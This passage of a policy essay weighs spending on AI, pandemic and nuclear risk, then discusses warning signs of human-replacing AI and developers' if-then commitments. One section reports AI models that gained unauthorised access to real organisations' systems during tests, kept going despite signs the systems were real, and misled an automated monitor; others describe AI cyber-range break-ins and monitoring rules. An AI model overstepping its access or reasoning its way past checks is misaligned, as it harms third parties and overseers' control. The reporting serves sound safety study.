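The risk that deserves the largest total budget may not be the best use of the next dollar, because the most useful work on it may already be funded. The tournament's organisers therefore asked about additional and total spending separately. They asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and assign 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything.

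Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share of the $10,000 and of the researchers. Before the tournament, they also gave it the largest share of the $50 billion. Afterwards, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war and put AI second. They apparently thought nuclear war deserved more money in total, but that AI was so underfunded that an extra dollar would do more good there.

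They gave those answers in 2022, and spending has since grown. A rough calculation of what this could change assumes, as Cotton-Barratt did for research, that each doubling of work helps by the same amount, and that AI and nuclear risk are equally easy to reduce. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the risk divided by current spending. With the superforecasters' risks of 2.1% for AI and 4% for nuclear war, AI grants of $550 million and the $2.4 billion nonproliferation budget, the next dollar does more than twice as much good on AI. If AI grants reach $1.8 billion, it does about 1.4 times as much good on nuclear war. With the AI experts' 12% risk, it does about four times as much good on AI even at that higher level of grants.

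The spending totals aren't really comparable, so donors can't use the ratios to decide where to give. But the ratios do show that one year's growth in funding can reverse an argument based on neglectedness, so donors should recheck such arguments every year.

### Pricing a package of measures

To decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, governments start with the *value of a statistical life*, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021.

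Shulman and Thornley apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a 17% chance over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Using Ord's 10% for AI this way probably overstates the deaths, because his definition of existential catastrophe also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate.

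They then price a ten-year package of measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points:

1. Five ninths of the world's people would die in the smallest catastrophe they count, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
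3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the government's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and officials discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package's benefit exceeds its cost, and by a much wider margin under less cautious assumptions. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

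The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest step in the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and asserting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this "a low bar", and it may be, but the estimate rests on judgment. On their cautious assumptions, the package is worth $400 billion only if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.06 points.

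The package is also unevenly divided. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs itemised in a footnote, nearly $300 billion is for pandemic measures, such as vaccines and a network to test wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion is for AI and about the same for nuclear war. A government could therefore accept the calculation for the whole package and still not know whether the AI portion was worthwhile.

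For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley have a better argument that doesn't rely on forecasts of anything unprecedented, and nobody can make the same argument for AI yet. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and they assume a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, a 1% chance each year. Cutting that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and their proposed measures would cost slightly less.

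### How much of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers AI alone, using the response to COVID-19 as a benchmark. COVID-19 had a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk, so comparable spending might make sense. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for COVID-19.

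He then derives a formula for the share of income, s, that people should spend on reducing the risk:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones considers 0.01 a cautious guess. He sets the risk at 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so people should spend almost 1.8% of national income.

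Jones' full model allows for diminishing returns. In its main version, half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, and spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because he was unsure of these inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of income, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

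The best amount to spend therefore depends heavily on which forecasters are right. With Jones' main values for everything else, his equation gives zero spending if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, comes to about 0.05% a decade, so the best amount would be zero. The AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% a decade, which would justify spending a little over 5% of national income. Spreading the risk evenly is unrealistic, though, since more of it would fall in the coming decade if AI arrives soon.

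Nobody has evidence for the effectiveness figures either. One per cent of American output is nearly $300 billion, more than 500 times what the main funders gave to AI safety worldwide in 2025, and the field couldn't absorb that much quickly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches an even larger figure, finding that people should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even if the risk is as low as the most sceptical experts think. But it assumes that the spending would make AI completely safe, so its estimate is of what guaranteed safety would be worth and is little help in valuing a programme that might not work.

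Jones also assumes that companies will build the AI whatever happens, which leaves out pacing.

### One formula, two programmes

The method is easier to check on a single programme than on a package. Leaving out the discount for later benefits, the calculation is:

benefit = people × value of a statistical life × reduction in each person's risk of death

For 330 million Americans and a value of $10 million, lowering everyone's risk by one in 10,000 is worth $330 billion.

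We can compare a ten-year pandemic programme with a ten-year AI programme. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament to estimate a person's average yearly chance of dying in a biological catastrophe. The estimate is 0.0021% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385% from the experts', or 0.021% and 0.385% over ten years. For AI, the tournament's extinction estimates give ten-year chances of about 0.05% and 0.4%, respectively. The AI figures leave out disasters short of extinction, so they are too low if anything.

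The shares of the risk that the programmes remove are invented.

| Programme | Benefit with superforecasters' risks | Benefit with experts' risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic programme that removes 10% of the risk | $70 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| AI programme that removes 1% of the risk | $16 billion | $130 billion |
| AI programme that removes 10% of the risk | $160 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The number of people and the value of a life are the same in every row, so they don't affect the ranking. Using the experts' figures instead of the superforecasters' makes every benefit at least eight times as large, but it doesn't put the weaker AI programme ahead of the pandemic one. The ranking depends mostly on how much of the risk each programme removes. To match the pandemic programme, an AI programme would have to remove about 4% of AI risk on the superforecasters' figures and about 10% on the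 experts'.

The comparison also depends on what each programme costs. If both cost $20 billion (also an invented figure), the superforecasters' figures give $3.50 of benefit per dollar for the pandemic programme and 80 cents for the weaker AI programme, which would fail the test. If the AI programme cost only $2 billion, it would return $8 per dollar, more than the pandemic programme. Such a difference in cost is plausible, since AI makes up only a small part of Shulman and Thornley's budget.

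The amount of risk removed per dollar therefore decides the comparison, and for AI it is the input with the least evidence. The calculation gives good reason to spend more against both dangers, since both programmes are worthwhile on many plausible inputs, but it can't show which should come first.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society shouldn't necessarily prevent every catastrophe whose prevention is worth its cost when considered alone. If each of five dangers seemed to justify spending a quarter of national income, no country could pay for all five. This problem matters for estimates as large as Jones', but hardly for a $20 billion programme.

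### What the method doesn't count

These calculations count almost only people now alive. Jones' main results give no weight to future generations. About 80% of the benefit in Shulman and Thornley's calculation goes to Americans alive in 2025, and that part alone is worth $517 billion, more than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley leave out later generations because a government that gave overwhelming weight to people not yet born would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it.

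Counting future people would favour preparing for AI over the other dangers, because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear one. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present one, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of income. Thorstad's objections apply to claims about how much more weight the future deserves.

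The method also leaves out harms that don't kill anyone. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Because the method multiplies lives by dollars, it assigns a cost of zero to a bloodless dictatorship. It leaves out benefits to other countries too, although a vaccine or a safer AI would protect people everywhere.

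### How the dangers affect each other

AI, war and pandemics are budgeted separately, but one danger can cause another. In the 2026 survey, the forecasters who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in the other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought war and disease remained serious dangers even without AI.

The clearest connection is between AI and engineered pathogens. A growing number of people already have the skills to cause a biological disaster, and AI that works as well as a leading biochemist could give those skills to many more. Jones imagines a data centre full of such experts inventing a virus ten times as deadly and as contagious as smallpox. Defences against pathogens would therefore also protect against this risk from AI. Monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material, for example, could detect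 a new virus whether a person or an AI had designed it.

This can change the result of the worked example. Suppose a third of the risk from AI comes from pathogens (another invented figure) and the pandemic programme removes 10% of that third. On the superforecasters' figures, this adds about $54 billion to the programme's $70 billion benefit. Some of that gain may be counted twice, since the forecasters may already have included AI-designed pathogens in their pandemic estimates.

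AI could also make war more likely. Countries racing to build it may trust each other less. Nuclear powers rely on being able to strike back after an attack. If new technology made a country doubt that it could strike back, that country might be tempted to strike first. Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments promise to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons and press other countries to do the same, which would cost very little.

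Bad relations between powers make the other dangers worse. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board lists geopolitical fragmentation among the things weakening the world's defences against disease, according to Dawan Africa's *World still vulnerable to major pandemics despite increased health investment, report warns* (2026). Such fragmentation would also make an agreement to slow AI development harder to reach and verify.

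Some donors already fund work on several of these dangers at once. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, funds unofficial talks between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear stability and emerging threats. These grants count as spending on preventing war, but the diplomats could later use the same contacts to negotiate over AI.

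## Whether present capabilities are an early warning

A government that doesn't know when human-replacing AI will arrive could watch for signs of it and adjust its spending as they appear. How well this works depends on the kind of warning it gets.

A *warning sign* is an observation that is more likely if human-replacing AI is near than if it is far off. An AI that did a month of an accountant's work without help might be one. A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger, such as an AI system disabling a hospital's computers during a routine task. A *fire alarm* is a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act at once, which it can do even if it is poor evidence of danger. Most office fire alarms are drills or burnt toast, but people leave the building anyway because they know everyone else has heard the alarm too.

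### The smoke-filled room

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for AGI before AGI existed. He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, participants filled in questionnaires in a small room, alone or in groups of three. After a few minutes, the experimenters released white smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

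According to the blog post *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of the people who were alone reported the smoke. When three ordinary participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the participant reported it 10% of the time.

If three people each independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it 98% of the time. A rate of 38% is what we would expect if each person's chance were about 15%. One explanation is that people in groups leave the responsibility to others. Yudkowsky stressed another, that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone tries to look calm and takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

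He thought many people who call AGI too uncertain to act on are in the same position. He suggested they check by imagining that everyone else gave AGI the same odds they do and considered it proper to prepare. If they would then prepare without hesitation, uncertainty isn't what is stopping them now.

The experiment is a narrow basis for this argument because it included only eight groups of three. The podcast Skeptoid describes a later study of video recordings from three places, in which someone intervened in about 90% of public conflicts, and most often when many bystanders were present. Since a fight is easy to recognise but smoke from a vent might be steam, the two results suggest that people hesitate mainly when the evidence is ambiguous. An unmistakable AI incident might therefore get a much quicker response than Yudkowsky expected.

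### Inventors who were surprised

Yudkowsky also argued that experts often don't know when an invention is close, even when they are about to make it themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, the year Szilárd thought of the chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first self-sustaining one.

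Yudkowsky thought experts judge how far away an invention is by how hard the problem feels with their present tools, and it feels hard until someone solves it. Most also don't know what the leading team knows. At one conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers, one of them a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. He concluded that the panel's long forecasts weren't based on a real model of progress.

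These cases show that a confident long forecast can be badly wrong, but Yudkowsky picked them because the forecasts were wrong. He admitted that people also said "fifty years" when an invention really was fifty years off. Experts have also been much too optimistic. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The history is a good reason to treat an early arrival as possible, but it does little to show that one is likely.

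### What has happened since 2017

Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the argument. AI has passed milestones that would have seemed decisive in 2017, yet published forecasts of when human-replacing AI will arrive still differ by decades. He was also right that progress would surprise people in the field, as it did in mathematics.

He was less accurate about who would be worried. He expected the heads of major AI laboratories to keep writing articles against alarm until the end, and people to be embarrassed to say that AGI was even ten years away. Instead, the chief executive of Anthropic campaigns for slower development, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked for the means to slow it down.

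Yudkowsky allowed that people might lose their embarrassment about AGI very shortly before it arrived, when the signs had become blatant. People now talk openly about AGI, so either this part of his prediction was wrong or AGI is very close, and nobody can yet tell which.

### How much a sign should count

Without an agreed signal that human-replacing AI is near, a government has to weigh signs whose meaning people dispute. A sign should change the government's forecast only to the extent that it is more likely to appear when such AI is near than when it isn't.

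Suppose a government thinks human-replacing AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied for AGI. It then observes a sign that is three times as likely to appear if the AI will arrive by 2039 as if it won't. Out of 100 possible worlds, the AI arrives by then in 20 and doesn't in 80. If the sign appears in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, it appears in 12 worlds where the AI arrives by 2039 and 16 where it doesn't. Observing the sign therefore raises the probability from 20% to 12 in 28, or about 43%.

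Not finding a sign is also evidence. If the government looks for this sign and doesn't find it, the AI is near in only 8 of the remaining 72 worlds, so the chance that it is near falls to 11%.

The table shows how the result depends on the strength of the sign and on the starting estimate.

| How likely the sign is if AI is near, compared with if it isn't | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
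|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 7% | 27% | 60% |
| 3 times as likely | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| 10 times as likely | 34% | 71% | 91% |

Two people can agree on how strongly a piece of evidence suggests that AGI is near and still reach very different conclusions, because they started from very different estimates. This may explain why the same news leaves some people certain that AGI is imminent and others unmoved.

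Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. If one improvement in training made AI better at both mathematics and hacking, impressive results in both are only slightly stronger evidence than a result in one. The starting estimate must also predate the evidence used to update it. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 already reflects METR's finding that research had sped up, so adjusting the forecast for that finding would give it too much weight.

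Early achievements can also mislead because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, the first impressive things machines do tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine could win at chess with methods that were useful for little else. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, a stronger sign because its methods were more general.

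### The milestones of 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped find the proof, and a computer checked every step. Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers customers' questions, so the proof is a much better early warning of human-replacing AI than a chess machine's victory.

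But work that a computer can check suits AI unusually well, and Claude also had expert help. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that human-replacing AI is near. If they think mathematics is a special case, they might judge the proof 1.5 times as likely if such AI is near as if it is not, which would raise their estimate to 27%. If they think originality was the main obstacle, they might use a ratio of three or more, which would raise it to at least 43%.

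AI agents can also now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is more directly relevant to replacement, because much paid work consists of long tasks in which people have to notice and fix their own mistakes. But some forecasters had expected this progress. Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete six-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and in October that seemed on track. The progress should change the minds of people who thought the trend would stop, but it gives people who already expected the trend to continue little reason to change their forecasts.

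AI progress in computer security has been faster than projected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. That revision raises the expected growth over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. Later models exceeded even the faster projection.

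AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder tests. The hardest, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

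The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a cyber test range, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 of its runs, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

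*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than an attack on a real company. Nobody defended the network during the attacks. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards.

These conditions matter a great deal to a company assessing the safety of its own network, but less for judging how close human-replacing AI is. Given only a goal, the models worked for many hours, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. That resembles skilled work without supervision. But it is as clear whether a break-in has succeeded as whether a proof has, so the result adds less to the evidence from mathematics than success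 would at a job where success is harder to judge, such as running a school for a year.

### Easy questions that AI still gets wrong

Some of the evidence points the other way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four versions correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.

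Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. For one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on visual ones.

An AI that miscounts mugs can't safely stock a pharmacy on its own. Such failures are more likely if human-replacing AI is far off than if it is near, so they should lower the estimated chance that it is near, by the same calculation that raised it. If they are twice as likely, the 43% in the earlier example falls back to 27%.

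Two details weaken this sign. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. People also made mistakes. Individual testers got 91% of the original questions right, even though the benchmark had already dropped any that fewer than three of four testers could solve.

The models are also improving quickly. On the strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 83% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92%, while Claude Fable rose from 50% in version 5.1 to 74% in version 5.2. At that rate, this evidence against an early arrival could disappear within a few versions.

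People were least accurate on mathematics and reasoning, where the models did best, and most accurate on images, where the models did worst. So for now, a person and an AI working together should catch mistakes that either would miss alone, which gives employers a reason to keep both.

### Models that entered real systems

Incidents are better evidence of how dangerous AI is than of when it will replace people. A fairly weak system can do damage if someone connects it to the wrong network, and a system that could replace most workers might never do any.

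Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. OpenAI had disclosed a breakout by its own models nine days earlier. Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting records for METR. Its first search had missed those records, so outside scrutiny helped uncover an early warning.

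In all four cases, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the real internet. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, which kept describing their surroundings as simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and admitted it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

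One model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, although reruns suggested that this was partly luck. Claude Mythos 5 usually continued in reruns even when investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide what they had done, worked with other AI systems or had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

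A setup error can't explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected ordinary testing to catch dangerous behaviour before anyone trusted a machine with important work. The incidents happened during tests and newer models have behaved better, which partly supports their view. In a simulated version of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

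But Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One type of automated monitor would also have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. METR is now investigating independently, which matters because a company has an incentive to judge its own products favourably. On present evidence, the incidents make it somewhat more likely that more capable systems will be hard to control, but they hardly change the estimate of when those systems will arrive.

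### Deciding in advance

People who disagree about what a warning means can still agree beforehand on what to do if a particular one appears. The if-then commitments that MacAskill and Moorhouse favour are meant to secure such agreement. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In his version, the developer also promises to delay a model if the safeguards aren't ready.

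His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that users could not get this help and that terrorists could not steal the model. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model, or even store it.

The idea appeals to both sides of the argument about timing, so they can agree on it without settling that argument. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon think the commitment will soon bring strong safeguards, and people who expect them much later, or never, think it will require little more than running the tests.

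The hardest part is knowing when a model has reached the threshold. Developers can't let volunteers build a real weapon as a test, so they mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these probably can't do the harder task, but doing well doesn't show that it can. A model can also become more capable after testing, when someone gives it better tools. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards take effect when a capability seems close.

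He also says these commitments suit sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many smaller incidents. This limit matters here because AI may replace workers one task at a time, with no test result marking when a government should act.

### What companies, governments and the public have done

OpenAI's safety policy sets a "Critical" threshold for computer security. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. In August 2026, Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

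OpenAI responded before it was certain. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company temporarily slowed the scaling of its models, including by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also adopted a rule that automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the training run or test if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company again paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

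In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it Critical. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI's earlier rules let it continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was below Critical. A release with strong safeguards could meet that rule, but the company itself decides whether its safeguards are strong enough. The record so far shows that a threshold can stop work for about two weeks, but not that one could stop a company for a year.

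Anthropic's record is less encouraging. Under its policy in 2024, the company promised to pause development if the required safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a critical statement from the Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, releasing a company if a rival without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes companies more willing to commit, but the commitment then no longer binds them in the kind of race where restraint matters most.

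He concluded that the commitments would eventually need the force of law, and thought governments might be ready to write such laws from about 2026. American states have begun to pass related laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the act covers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

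These requirements make it harder for companies to keep warnings to themselves. But publishing a plan and reporting an incident are much easier than stopping work, and a company can do both while continuing to train a stronger model.

The public is already worried about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

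Polls like these may weaken the effect Yudkowsky described. People in the smoke-filled room could not see that the others were worried, but anyone can now read that most Americans are uneasy about AI. The greater obstacle may be that people who share the worry disagree about what to do and who should bear the burden.

### When the clearest warning comes last

The International AI Safety Report describes an *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may have too little time to protect people.

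How early a warning has to come depends on how long safeguards take to build and how fast AI improves. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete security tasks that take a person 60 hours, and the necessary safeguards take a year to build. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every eight months, work on the safeguards must start when AI can manage about 21 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, work must start at about 10 hours, when the danger looks much more remote and fewer people will support paying for safeguards. If a government relied on the older eight-month estimate and waited until 21 hours, but the doubling time was actually 4.7 months, it would have only about seven months to do a year's work.

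Governments could reduce the dilemma by making decisions early, even if the measures come later. The news site Transformer describes a proposal from prominent researchers for a blueprint that matches conditions that might arise, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with possible policy responses. A government could then postpone an expensive measure without restarting the argument when the evidence arrives.

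Yudkowsky would doubt that people who postpone action will follow through. When MIRI was raising money in its early years, he noticed that people who intended to donate "next year" often put it off again when that year came. He advised anyone who planned to work on alignment later to write down their best plan every six months and publish it, even if it was bad.

A government could apply the same discipline to its blueprint by naming the official who must act at each threshold and rehearsing the response every year. It would also have to check that each threshold leaves enough time to put the measure it triggers in place. If an inspection agency takes 13 years to set up, the government can't wait to start until it has a test result that may come only two years before the AI does.
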